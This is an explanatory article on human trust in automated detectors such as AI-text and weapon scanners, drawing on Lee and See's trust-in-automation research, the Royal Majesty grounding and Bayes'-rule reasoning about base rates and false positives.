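# Human trust in automated detection tools: stated limits, human review and rules for use

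## What detection tools report and how people misjudge them

A detection tool, or detector, examines a case and reports whether it contains some target, or how likely it is to. The case may be an essay, a video, an X-ray, a suitcase or a card payment, and the target is whatever the user is looking for. A person, such as a teacher or a radiologist, usually still has to decide what to do about the student or patient, usually without a quick way to check whether the report is correct.

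The tools in common use differ a good deal in what they examine:

- AI-text detectors take a passage of writing and estimate how probably a language model produced it.
- Deepfake detectors search pictures, video or recorded speech for traces of generation or alteration by software.
- Mammography aids mark suspicious areas on a breast X-ray, or score the whole examination, for a radiologist who reads the same images.
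- Baggage and weapon scanners search X-ray images of luggage, or sensor readings from people walking through a gate, for guns, knives and explosives.
- Face recognition, as police and security staff use it, compares a face on camera with a list of wanted faces and reports any close match.
- Fraud screening scores payments, insurance claims or benefit applications, so that staff can hold back the doubtful ones.

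### Scores, thresholds and flags

Most of these tools first compute a score for each case, which rises with the strength of the evidence for the target. They then flag the case if its score is above a threshold that the maker or the buyer has chosen. The score ranks cases from less to more suspicious, but it isn't necessarily a probability. In some tools, close to nine in ten cases with a score of 0.9 do contain the target, but the mechanism doesn't guarantee this, so somebody has to check it. The flag discards most of the information in the score, so an essay just over the threshold and an essay far above it can reach the teacher's screen with the same red mark.

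Since the target is either present or absent, and the tool either raises a flag or stays silent, four outcomes are possible. A flag on a case that contains the target is a hit, and a flag on a case without it is a false positive (engineers often say "false alarm"). Silence on a case that contains the target is a miss. Silence on a case without it is a correct silence. To take an invented example, suppose that a university runs 1,000 essays through an AI-text detector, and that a language model wrote 100 of them while students wrote the other 900. The counts might come out like this:

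| | Flag | Silence | All essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 90 hits | 10 misses | 100 |
| Student-written | 45 false positives | 855 correct silences | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of cases with the target that the tool flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the target that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Unlike these two measures of the tool, the base rate describes the essays. It is the share of all examined cases that contain the target, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Raising the tool's threshold would reduce false positives but increase misses, and lowering it would do the reverse.

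The teacher never sees this table, because filling it in would require knowing who wrote each essay. She sees either a flag, which may be a hit or a false positive, or no flag, which may be correct or a miss. She has to judge a flag from the tool's general record, the base rate (which strongly affects how likely a flag is to be correct) and whatever else she knows about the student, and she can easily trust it too much or too little.

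### The Royal Majesty

Researchers who study automation named both errors long before anyone ran an essay through a detector. Misuse means relying on an automated system when one should not, and disuse means rejecting a system that would have helped. *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review of research on trust in machines by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See, gives an example of each. Its example of misuse took place on the bridge of a cruise ship.

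On June 10, 1995, the Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The ship was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Lee and See write that it drifted off course for 24 hours. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which officially investigated the accident, reported in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) that the crew failed to notice the navigation error for more than 34 hours, nearly the whole voyage.

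The cable to the GPS antenna came apart at a connection 52 minutes after the ship left port. The receiver lost its satellite data and switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from the ship's speed and compass heading with no correction for wind or current. It chirped for one second. From then on, its small screen displayed the letters SOL and DR, meaning that the satellite position was no longer valid. The autopilot's software did not detect the change and kept steering by the estimated positions while the wind and sea slowly pushed the ship to the west-southwest.

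The ship's autopilot had a detector for bad position data, an alarm that sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate were more than 200 metres apart. Here the distance between the two positions was the score and 200 metres was the threshold. But once the GPS receiver had switched to dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed almost exactly even though both were wrong. A stricter threshold would hardly have helped, because the score stayed close to zero while the ship was miles off its track.

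In the officers' experience, GPS trouble came with an erratic radar map and a sounding alarm. Neither occurred on this voyage, so they assumed the GPS was working. The NTSB thought they probably did not know of the alarm's limitation. It described their habit as "primary/backup inversion", Wiener and Curry's earlier term for a crew coming to depend on the backup warning and no longer looking at the primary indicator, in this case the letters on the GPS screen. The Board had found the same habit in an airliner crash in Michigan, where the crew had apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking the flaps by hand.

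The depth alarm also failed, because on this voyage it was set to 0 metres of water under the keel instead of the usual 3. The 0 setting is meant for harbours, where the alarm would otherwise sound all the time. At 3 metres, it would have sounded several times, perhaps as early as 40 minutes before the grounding.

The officers also had evidence from sources other than alarms. The chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes and assumed it was that buoy, but it was probably one marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer did not see the next buoy, but when the master asked, he said he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights to him where there should have been none, and then blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged the reports and did nothing. Following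 an automated report despite correct evidence against it is now called automation bias.

The officers had some reason to trust the GPS, which had worked well for three and a half years. The NTSB listed their overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, along with the cruise line's failure to train them in the system and deficiencies in the system's design and operating procedures. The manufacturer's manual warned that operators with little to do might fail to monitor the equipment, but the warning evidently made little difference. The master required his officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour, which seems a sensible check, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the plot could only repeat its error. A second receiver, using radio signals from land stations, displayed the correct position when the ship grounded, and regularly comparing the two should have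 exposed the fault.

### The paper mills

Lee and See give an example of disuse in which some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers, undermining their potential benefit. The case comes from Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, for which she interviewed workers about computers arriving in their workplaces. *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a review of the book in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes some of these workers, though not necessarily mill operators. One compared the change to driving down a highway with the lights out while someone else pressed the accelerator. Another felt as if he were riding a powerful horse while someone behind him held the reins. A third said that if he did what the computer told him, the computer was responsible.

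These complaints are about control and who answers for the result, not how often the computer was wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a similar case at an automated plant, where the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. She connected this with skill and status, since a job that consists only of monitoring is boring yet very responsible, and gives workers no chance to maintain the skills that the responsibility requires. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that better error rates alone may not win over people who reject a tool for such reasons.

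Another difficulty with the word "disuse" is that it presupposes a good tool. If a mill's controllers had run the process badly, the operators who rejected them would have been right. Likewise, a teacher is right to ignore a poor detector's flags. Nobody can identify misuse or disuse without knowing how well the tool performs on the cases in question.

### From monitoring to trust

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described much of what went wrong on the Royal Majesty twelve years before it ran aground. She argued that automation leaves people to watch for rare failures, which they are unable to do. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is not working,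 and operators do not monitor equipment well once it has run acceptably for a long time. Bainbridge pointed out that requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The officers of the Royal Majesty copied their hourly coordinates from the same screen that displayed the warning letters.

In a 1987 article, Bonnie Muir moved the discussion from attention to trust between humans and machines. She asked how to match a user's trust to what the machine can do, and her recommendations included making its decisions easier to interpret and its reliability plain to the user. Ten years later, Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. By abuse they meant designers and managers automating a task without regard for the people who must work with the result. They found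 that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which often occur because whoever set the trade-off between false alarms and misses had not considered the base rate. A user who ignores a detector's alarm may therefore be reacting to a mistake that someone else made before the system was switched on. Lee and See then combined this work with research on trust between people. They distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour, and used "overtrust" for trust above what a system's capabilities warrant and "distrust" for trust below it. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, still could find no definition of trust on which researchers agreed.

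These ideas must be applied to detectors with some care. The navigation system and the mill controllers acted on their own unless someone stepped in, whereas a detector of the kind described here makes a report and leaves the action to a person. Lee and See concede that treating reliance as all or nothing is a simplification, and with a detector the sensible response is often somewhere in between. A guard can open the suitcase, for example, and a teacher can ask to see the student's drafts. How much weight a flag should carry also varies with the score behind it and the other evidence, so a general instruction to trust the tool, or to be wary of it, will be wrong in many cases. Anyone deploying a detector needs to help its users trust each report as much as it deserves.

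## Lee and See's account of trust in automation

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be another person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. By 2004, researchers had also used the word for an expectation about what another party will do, a willingness to act on that expectation, and the vulnerable position of someone who has already acted.

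A radiologist who uses a mammography aid is both uncertain and vulnerable. She doesn't know whether the aid has missed a tumour, and if it has, her patient will suffer and she may have to answer for it. If she could find out at once and without effort, she wouldn't need to trust the aid.

### From belief to reliance

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, following a general model of behaviour proposed by the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. In this model, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Suppose a teacher hears from colleagues that an AI-text detector caught several students who later confessed, and she believes the story. Her belief leads to a favourable attitude towards the tool, which is her trust. She then intends to question any student whose essay the tool flags, and she relies on the tool when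 she actually questions one.

Trust combines with the user's workload, the effort of using the tool, the risk she perceives and her confidence in her own judgement to form an intention to rely on the tool, but she may still run out of time to act on that intention. Two teachers with equal trust can therefore rely on the same detector to very different degrees, and a teacher who refers every flagged essay may do so only because her university requires it. The number of flags that users act on is thus a poor measure of how much they trust the tool.

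Lee and See single out self-confidence among these other influences. Operators who had little trust in an automatic controller and much confidence in themselves tended to take over by hand, while those with low self-confidence were more inclined to leave the controller on. In a study of a navigation aid for drivers, errors reduced trust and reliance more among people driving in a familiar city than among people in an unfamiliar one. In another experiment, the automation's performance was based on the participants' own behaviour and exactly matched theirs, yet they had more confidence in themselves than in the automation. A teacher who is sure she knows her students' writing might likewise reject a detector that does no worse than she does.

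### Attitude or intention

The most widely cited definition at the time came from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's (1995) article on trust in organisations. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting them, even if that person cannot monitor or control them. This makes trust an intention, which comes one step after attitude in the chain from belief to behaviour.

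Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) argue in *Trust Us* that Lee and See agree with Mayer, Davis and Schoorman more than their different terms suggest. The paper's example is a driver who says she trusts her navigation system, which expresses an attitude, but then takes her usual route, which expresses an intention. Lee and See's "trust" is what Mayer, Davis and Schoorman call perceived trustworthiness. People weigh it against perceived risk, which Wisniewski and colleagues define as the gains and losses people expect if they do without the system, and then decide whether to accept the system's help.

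Much of the dispute is therefore about words, but it affects what counts as appropriate trust. Lee and See compare a person's attitude with the system's capability. Wisniewski and colleagues object that someone can judge a system accurately and still make the wrong decision about using it. Suppose an experienced bank clerk is better at spotting fraud than the bank's mediocre screening tool. She knows how mediocre the tool is, but she underrates herself and follows it. By Lee and See's definition she doesn't overtrust the tool, even though she shouldn't be following it. Their model can still explain her behaviour, because it includes self-confidence.

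Wisniewski and colleagues instead call trust appropriate when people make the decision they should, given the true prospects with and without the system. This definition has the opposite weakness. It would count a teacher who dislikes computers and ignores every flag as showing appropriate distrust of a poor detector, even though she would ignore an excellent one too. Someone judging a deployment probably needs to know both what users believe about the tool and what they do with it. The survey question "How much do you trust the detector?" covers only beliefs and attitudes. From here on, "trust" means the attitude.

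### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe the match between trust and capability in three ways. One is calibration, the correspondence between how much a person trusts a system and what the system can do. On a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below it. A guard who believes that a weapon scanner finds nearly every knife, when it finds about half, has trust well above the diagonal.

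Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If one of an airport's two baggage scanners is much better than the other, but a screener trusts it only slightly more, his trust has poor resolution.

Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of a system or a particular occasion. With high functional specificity, a user's trust varies with the function or mode in use. For example, a journalist may have good reason to trust a deepfake detector on altered faces but much less on cloned voices. With high temporal specificity, trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. A security officer whose cameras do badly in poor light would trust face recognition less at dusk. Lee and See also use temporal specificity to describe adjustments to a change of context, such as when a teacher adjusts her trust in a detector as she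 moves from marking long essays to marking short answers.

A user's trust in a tool can be well calibrated on average but wrong in every case. Suppose a detector is correct on 95 of 100 long essays but only 65 of 100 short answers, and a teacher marks equal numbers of each. She believes it is right 80% of the time, whatever the length. Her belief matches the tool's accuracy across all the work she marks, but she distrusts it on long essays and overtrusts it on short answers. A survey comparing average trust with average accuracy would not reveal either error.

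### What trust rests on

Lee and See group what people base trust on into three categories, taken from an earlier article by Lee and Neville Moray, a psychologist who supervised Lee's doctoral work. Performance is what the automation does, process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use falls within their intent. The table applies these categories to an imaginary AI-text detector at a university.

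| Basis | Information a teacher might have | What she might infer | What could make the inference wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | The detector gave correct reports on 40 essays whose authors the department knew | It will do about as well on this term's essays | This term's essays are shorter, or students have moved to a newer language model |
| Process | The detector measures how predictable each word is to a language model | Predictable wording points to a machine | Some students also write in a predictable way |
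| Purpose | The maker designed it to help teachers choose essays to discuss with students | A flag is a good reason for a conversation | The university uses flags as evidence in disciplinary hearings |

People also infer one basis of trust from another. A teacher who sees good results may infer that the method is sound, and one who knows the method may guess how well it will perform. According to Lee and See, trust that rests on several bases can be quite stable, while trust that rests on only one is fragile. A teacher who knows only that a detector has been right so far has little other reason to trust it after its first bad mistake.

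Muir, whose earlier work was on matching trust to capability, had expected trust in a machine to grow in stages, as in a close relationship, from predictability to dependability and finally faith. But she and Moray later found that operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of faith, before they had seen much of its behaviour. Lee and See conclude that trust depends on the information available and doesn't develop in fixed stages. This probably applies to most buyers of detectors, who read the maker's description before they see the tool flag anything. Experience then matters a lot, because in Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) operators' ratings of trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was.

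Purpose is the hardest of the three to apply to machines, because trust between people depends heavily on loyalty and goodwill, and a machine has no intentions. Lee and See acknowledge this but answer that automation embodies the intentions of its designers. With a detector, it seems better to look directly at the intentions of the people who make and adopt it. A maker may want to sell licences and a university may want to look strict about cheating, and neither aim necessarily matches a teacher's aim of treating her students fairly.

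Unlike a colleague, a machine has no opinion of its user. Lee and See discuss an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. The same automatic controller always took over, but some participants thought it was another operator. Their decision to hand over control depended on how trustworthy they thought they themselves appeared, which made no difference for participants who knew they were dealing with a machine. Trust in the machine was also more closely related to handing over control than trust in the supposed colleague was. The researchers suggested that operators may feel they share responsibility with a human colleague but bear it alone with a machine. The results give some support to using trust to explain reliance on automation, and they are a reason to be careful with findings that come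 only from studies of trust between people.

### Reasoning, association and feeling

Lee and See distinguish analytic, analogical and affective ways of processing the same information. In analytic processing, a person reasons from evidence, perhaps by estimating how often the tool is right and how serious a mistake would be. People ought to form their views of a detector this way, but Lee and See doubt that they often do, since even experts seldom make such calculations when they decide.

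The analogical route takes less effort. A person trusts the tool as much as others in its category, or relies on rules or reputation. A guard may trust a new scanner because it carries a familiar brand. Gossip can also increase trust. In an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, people responded to warnings more slowly as false alarms accumulated, but a rumour that understated how common false alarms were counteracted the delay.

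On the affective route, people feel reassured when a tool meets their expectations and let down when it violates them. Lee and See believe that feelings influence reasoning more than reasoning influences feelings. A teacher who was once embarrassed in front of a student because of a detector may be suspicious of its next flags, however good its overall record.

Lee and See's main evidence that emotion influences decisions comes from studies of gambling. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex could still reason but had weak emotional responses, and they chose badly in a simple card game. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before risky choices, and to avoid them, before they could say which choices were risky. These studies make it plausible that emotion also guides reliance on machines, but none of them involved automation. In a brain-imaging study of a cooperation game,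 one region became active when either a human or a computer partner cooperated, while another responded only to the human. The emotional side of trust in a machine may therefore be a weaker version of what people feel towards each other, or something different.

The evidence on appearance relates more closely to detection tools. In a survey of more than 1,400 people, a website's credibility depended heavily on features such as a quick response, a street address and photographs of the organisation. In experiments with automation that points out possible targets to an observer, more realistic images increased both trust and reliance. A coloured overlay on a mammogram or neat highlighting in an essay might have the same effect, even if the tool were no more accurate. Designers can also use appearance to help people judge reliability. When Montgomery and Sorkin varied the brightness of information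 sources according to their reliability, participants gave the more reliable ones more weight.

### The feedback loop

Trust affects how much people rely on a system, and reliance affects what they learn about it, which in turn affects their trust. Lee and See consider this loop essential for understanding why trust is sometimes stable and sometimes volatile. People who don't trust a system probably won't use it, so they have little chance to find out that it works. If they do trust it, they use it, see it succeed and trust it more. They may also check it less, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

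A small initial difference in trust can therefore become a large one. If two operators are equally skilled but one is slightly more inclined to trust machines, she may switch the automation on while he leaves it off. After a month, she has seen it work many times and he hasn't, and each has formed a habit that seems to confirm the first decision.

The loop should be weaker for detectors than for automatic controllers. An operator who runs a pump himself can't see how well the controller would have run it, and Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust may not recover fully after the automation improves. A teacher who doubts a detector can still look at its flags without acting on them, though she usually can't tell whether they are correct. Experience with a detector also gives much better information about some of its reports than about others. A guard who opens a flagged suitcase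 learns whether the scanner was right, but a guard who waves through an unflagged one learns nothing unless something goes wrong later.

Several experiments support the second half of the loop, in which people pay less attention to automation they trust. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that operators of a simulated plant looked more often at automation they did not trust. Lee and See also report that people monitoring very reliable automation often missed its failures if they had other tasks to do, while people with no other tasks noticed almost every failure. The first participants had little experience, so researchers repeated the work with experienced pilots and found the same result. Another study found it with rarer faults.

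It is tempting to call this complacency, but Moray (2003) offered another explanation. Attention is costly, and an operator with several jobs has to divide it. He may be following what Moray called a eutactic pattern, which balances the cost of looking against the probability that something is wrong. In symbols, a check is worthwhile if

p × L > c,

where p is the probability of an undetected failure, L is the loss if nobody finds it, and c is the cost of checking. To give an invented example, say that it costs a bank £4 of staff time to review a payment that its fraud screening has passed, and that an undetected fraud costs £800. A review pays for itself only if at least one passed payment in 200 is fraudulent. If the true rate is one in 2,000, the clerk who doesn't look is behaving sensibly, even though some fraud will get through.

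Moray is right that a missed failure isn't proof of overtrust, and anyone who alleges complacency should first say how often the operator ought to have looked. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempted this for a flight simulation. In that model, the best pattern of looking was the same whatever the automation's reliability. But applying the model to earlier experimental data showed that participants with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently. At least in those data, people don't seem to have divided their attention in the best way.

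The argument also holds only if somebody knows p, which requires checking some cases that the tool did not flag. It also matters who bears the consequences. The bank in the example bears both costs, but a teacher who doesn't check a flag saves her own time and may harm an innocent student. The defence fails completely for the Royal Majesty, because the officers could have compared the two receivers with very little effort and they risked losing the ship.

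### How fast trust changes

Lee and See report that trust falls over time after a fault and recovers over time after the repair. They distinguish acute faults, after which the system returns to its former capability, from chronic ones, which persist. A chronic fault also lowers trust, but trust may recover once operators understand the fault and learn to work around it.

They add that a first-order differential equation can describe the change, though they give it only in words. The simplest equation of this kind is

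dT/dt = (C − T)/τ.

Here T is a person's trust, C is the system's capability on the same scale, and t is time. The time constant τ (tau) determines how quickly trust catches up with capability. The equation means that trust moves towards capability at a speed proportional to the gap between them, so the change is fastest at first and then slows down. If capability jumps to a new value C and stays there, the solution is

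T(t) = C + (T₀ − C)e^(−t/τ),

where T₀ is trust at the moment of the jump. After one time constant about 37% of the gap remains, and after two about 14%.

Suppose a teacher's trust in a detector and the detector's capability are both 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Students then switch to a new language model, which the detector recognises less well, and its capability drops to 0.6. If her trust adjusts with a time constant of four weeks, it will be about 0.71 after four weeks and 0.64 after eight. She overtrusts the tool throughout, most of all in the first days, when she doesn't know that anything has changed.

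The equation assumes that the user keeps getting evidence about C, as operators of an automatic pump can by watching the flow. A teacher who never finds out who wrote the essays gets no such evidence, so her trust might stay at 0.9 indefinitely. For detectors, this limitation is more serious than any uncertainty about the value of τ.

The data behind the equation come from Lee and Moray's experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could run parts of the plant by hand or hand them over to automatic controllers. The experimenters introduced faults, and the participants rated their trust in the automation. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report, print the equation that Lee and Moray fitted to their 1992 results. Multiplied out, it is

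trust now = 0.570 × previous trust − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × previous fault + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × previous performance.

Trust is a rating from 1 to 10, performance is a percentage of the best possible, and the fault term is a code from 1 to 4 for faults of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%. With a factor of 0.570, a little over half of any disturbance in trust carries over to the next rating, a time constant of about 1.8 ratings. Assuming for simplicity that performance stays the same, a single 30% fault immediately lowers trust by about 2.2 points. Trust is then 0.4 points lower at the next rating than it would have been without the fault, and 0.2 points lower at the one after. If the fault persists, the reduction grows to 2.6 points, then 2.8, and levels off at about 3.1.

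Moray told Raeth and Reising that looking back more than one step had not improved the model's fit. But the participants were inexperienced, and Raeth and Reising suspected that experienced pilots would take more of the past into account. When they gave their simulated experienced pilots a longer memory, those pilots lost slightly less trust after a failure. This result follows from the assumption of a longer memory, so it is not evidence about real pilots.

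Lee and See, citing a later article by Lee and Moray from 1994, write that a time-series equation explained between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on automation. The model in Lee's dissertation, which has the same title as the article, combined trust with self-confidence and each operator's bias for or against automation. It explained from 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers, and a further experiment replicated the result with different faults. This is a very good fit for a model of human behaviour, but it came from a handful of laboratory experiments with one simulated plant. Models of this type also predict partly from what operators did just before, so some of the fit may reflect people's tendency to carry on as they were, which Lee and See call inertia.

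A single time constant is too simple in any case. Lee and See cite evidence that an automated system's worst behaviour has the greatest influence on trust, that early experience has a lasting effect, and that trust may fall steeply once reliability drops below a certain point. Estimates of that point range from 60% to 90%, so it is of little use as a general rule. A fault's predictability mattered as much as its size. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large, constant one, and people continued to rely on faulty automation if they already knew of the fault. This suggests that users may tolerate a detector's known weakness on short answers more readily than errors that seem unpredictable. The shape of these changes in trust remains an open question, and Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues more recently gave the need to explore them as the reason for two new experiments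 in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*.

### Differences between users

Lee and See's model includes the individual user, the organisation and the surrounding culture, but they acknowledge that very little research had examined any of these in relation to automation. Surprisingly, in a study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures in one condition, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See compare this with findings that people who readily trust others are no more gullible and can be better at predicting who deserves trust. They tentatively suggest that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust. If so, an employer who picked only sceptics to review a detector's flags might get worse reviewers.

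Hoff and Bashir (2015) emphasized these differences more in a later review, also titled *Trust in Automation*. They searched for experiments published between January 2002 and June 2013 and found 127 suitable studies in 101 papers. From these they derived three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust varies with circumstances such as task difficulty and workload. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system and has seen it do.

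The layers can help explain why someone distrusts a tool. One teacher may ignore a detector because she is wary of all software, another because she has no time to follow up a flag during marking week, and a third because it flagged an essay that the student could prove he had written. Showing them the detector's test results might help the third teacher but would probably do little for the other two. In Lee and See's scheme, though, the second teacher may not distrust the detector at all, since workload can stop people from relying on a tool they trust. Hoff and Bashir's review included studies that measured either trust or related behaviour, so it does not always distinguish the two.

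### Design advice

Lee and See end with recommendations, which they call tentative. The first is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." A maker who only wants customers to trust a detector more can succeed by making it look impressive, and will then have produced overtrust unless the tool deserves it. Most of their other advice concerns what users should be able to see and what training should cover:

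- Show how the automation has performed in the past, and how its performance depended on the situation. For an AI-text detector this would mean separate results for long essays and short answers.
- Make the method easier to follow, by simplifying it or by showing intermediate results that the user can understand.
- Explain what the designers built the automation for and the range of uses they had in mind, in terms of the user's own goals.
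- Train users in how reliable the automation is likely to be, how it works, what it is for, and how different situations affect it.
- Be careful with human features such as a conversational voice, which may raise false expectations.
- Help users recognise what sort of situation they are in and how capable the automation is there.
- Assess users' trust by its calibration, resolution and specificity, especially if the automation's performance varies a lot with context.
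- Take account of the organisation, including cultural differences and gossip about what the automation can do.
- Consider giving the automation the final authority over some decisions that leave no time for a person to act.

The last item hardly applies to the tools described here, because an accusation of cheating can wait a day. The advice about performance has better support. Pilots who knew that a display predicting aircraft movements was not fully reliable divided their attention more appropriately between the prediction and the raw data, and training helped air traffic controllers to match their trust to how reliable a decision aid was in different situations. Lee and See extrapolate much of the remaining advice from research on websites, organisations and trust between people, as they partly acknowledge. This advice seems reasonable, but it needs testing on the people who will use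 the tool.

Lee and See distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs well, from trustable automation, whose capabilities people can judge correctly. These two aims can conflict, because the most accurate method may be so complex that nobody can tell when it will fail. They suggest that a simpler, less capable system would sometimes be the better choice, because people would know when to rely on it. They give no example and leave the matter to further research. For a detector, the better choice would depend on how much less accurate the simpler tool is and how many of its errors users would catch.

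## Working out what a flag is worth

To know how far to trust a detector's flag, people need its value, the probability that a flagged case contains the target. Makers often advertise a low false positive rate, which is easy to misread. If a detector flags 1% of student-written essays, a teacher may conclude that a flagged essay is 99% certain to be AI-written. But the 1% is a share of student-written essays, not of flagged essays, so the value of a flag can be close to 99% or far below it.

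### From error rates to probabilities

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, connects the two quantities. Suppose a tool examines N cases. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Then bN cases contain the target, and the tool flags dbN of them. The other (1 − b)N cases don't contain it, and the tool flags f(1 − b)N of those. The value of a flag is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

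v = db / (db + f(1 − b)).

The table gives the counts for 10,000 cases and a tool with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| Base rate | Cases with the target | Correct flags | False flags | Value of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | about 100 | 8% |

The tool is equally good in every row. The number of correct flags falls from 900 to 9, while the number of false flags hardly changes because most cases lack the target at all three base rates. If one visitor in 1,000 carries a weapon into a concert, a guard who assumes every alarm from a scanner with these error rates means a weapon will be wrong eleven times out of twelve. The alarm still raises the probability of a weapon from 0.1% to 8%, which is surely enough to justify opening a bag.

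Unlike a flag, the absence of a flag becomes more reliable as targets become rarer, mainly because there are fewer to miss. At a base rate of 10%, the tool misses 100 targets among about 9,000 unflagged cases, or about one in 90. At 0.1%, it misses one among nearly 10,000.

The same rule is easier to use with odds, the probability that the case contains the target divided by the probability that it doesn't:

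odds after the flag = odds before the flag × d/f.

The factor d/f, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio, is 90 for this tool. At a base rate of 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to 90:99, which gives the 48% probability in the table. A flag is more likely right than wrong if the base rate exceeds 1 in 91, or about 1.1%. False positives matter so much because halving their rate doubles the factor, while raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% increases it only from 90 to 100.

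Pangram, a company that sells an AI-text detector, used this reasoning against a competitor in its *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024). It put the competitor's false positive rate at 9.24% and argued that most of the documents the competitor flagged would be human-written, because most documents are. If the competitor's detector catches 90% of AI-written documents, this is true when fewer than about 9% of all documents checked are AI-written.

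### The unknown base rate

A university doesn't know how many of its students' essays are AI-written. Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, argue that this rules out using AI-text detectors in education. They apply a tool with the same error rates as above to 1,000 papers. A flag is right 47.6% of the time if 10 of the papers are AI-generated, 90.9% if 100 are, and 97.5% if 300 are. Since the true number "cannot be known in practice", they conclude that nobody can know the probability that a flagged paper is AI-generated. They argue that a flag therefore can't meet the balance of probabilities, the standard many universities use, which requires showing that misconduct is more likely than not. A working group at Mount Royal University in Canada (2026) repeated the argument when it advised instructors to avoid detectors.

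The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion is too strong. The university can say that a flag is more likely right than wrong if it has good reason to believe that the base rate exceeds 1.1%, even if it doesn't know the exact rate. If the rate is between 5% and 40%, the probability that a flag is right is between 83% and 98%, a wide range but well above half.

The university also has a number that Bassett and colleagues leave out, the share of all essays that the tool flags. Call it q. False flags can't make up more than a share f of all essays, so whatever the base rate and the detection rate,

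v ≥ 1 − f/q.

If a detector with a false positive rate of 1% flags 10% of the essays, at most one flag in ten is false. If it flags only 1.1% of them, nearly all of the flags could be false. A university can therefore use its own flag counts to work out which row of the table probably applies to it.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero, a commercial detector, on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. The company gave them free access, and the admissions office itself did not use a detector. In the three years before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT, GPTZero labelled 0.1% to 0.3% of essays as AI-written with high confidence, which directly measures its false positive rate on this programme's essays. In 2025 it labelled 29.4% of essays that way. If the false positive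 rate had not changed, at most about one in 100 of the 2025 flags was false. The researchers could not measure how often GPTZero missed AI-written essays, because they had no essays known to be AI-written, but this estimate doesn't depend on the miss rate.

Bassett and colleagues object to this kind of test because students now read a great deal of AI-written text and may have begun to write like it, so essays from before ChatGPT may be a poor guide to essays written today. The objection is fair, but for half of the 2025 flags to be wrong, GPTZero would have to flag at least 17% of the essays that applicants wrote themselves, more than 50 times its highest rate on essays from before ChatGPT. It seems unlikely that human writing has changed that much in three years, although these data can't exclude it.

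The admissions result depends on counting only Pangram's strict label as a flag. If the "mixed" label also counts, Pangram flagged at least one essay from 6% to 12% of applicants in the years before ChatGPT. The result also depends on whether one counts essays or people, because each applicant submitted five essays and so had five chances of a false flag. At a false-flag rate of 1% per essay, a student who hands in 40 essays during a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent.

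The remaining difficulty is that a base rate describes a group. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. Applying Bayes' rule mechanically would make the same flag count more against an international applicant because of what others in her group did. Many people would find that unfair even if the probabilities were right. The programme's base rate is also irrelevant to an essay written in a supervised exam.

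### Other evidence in the case

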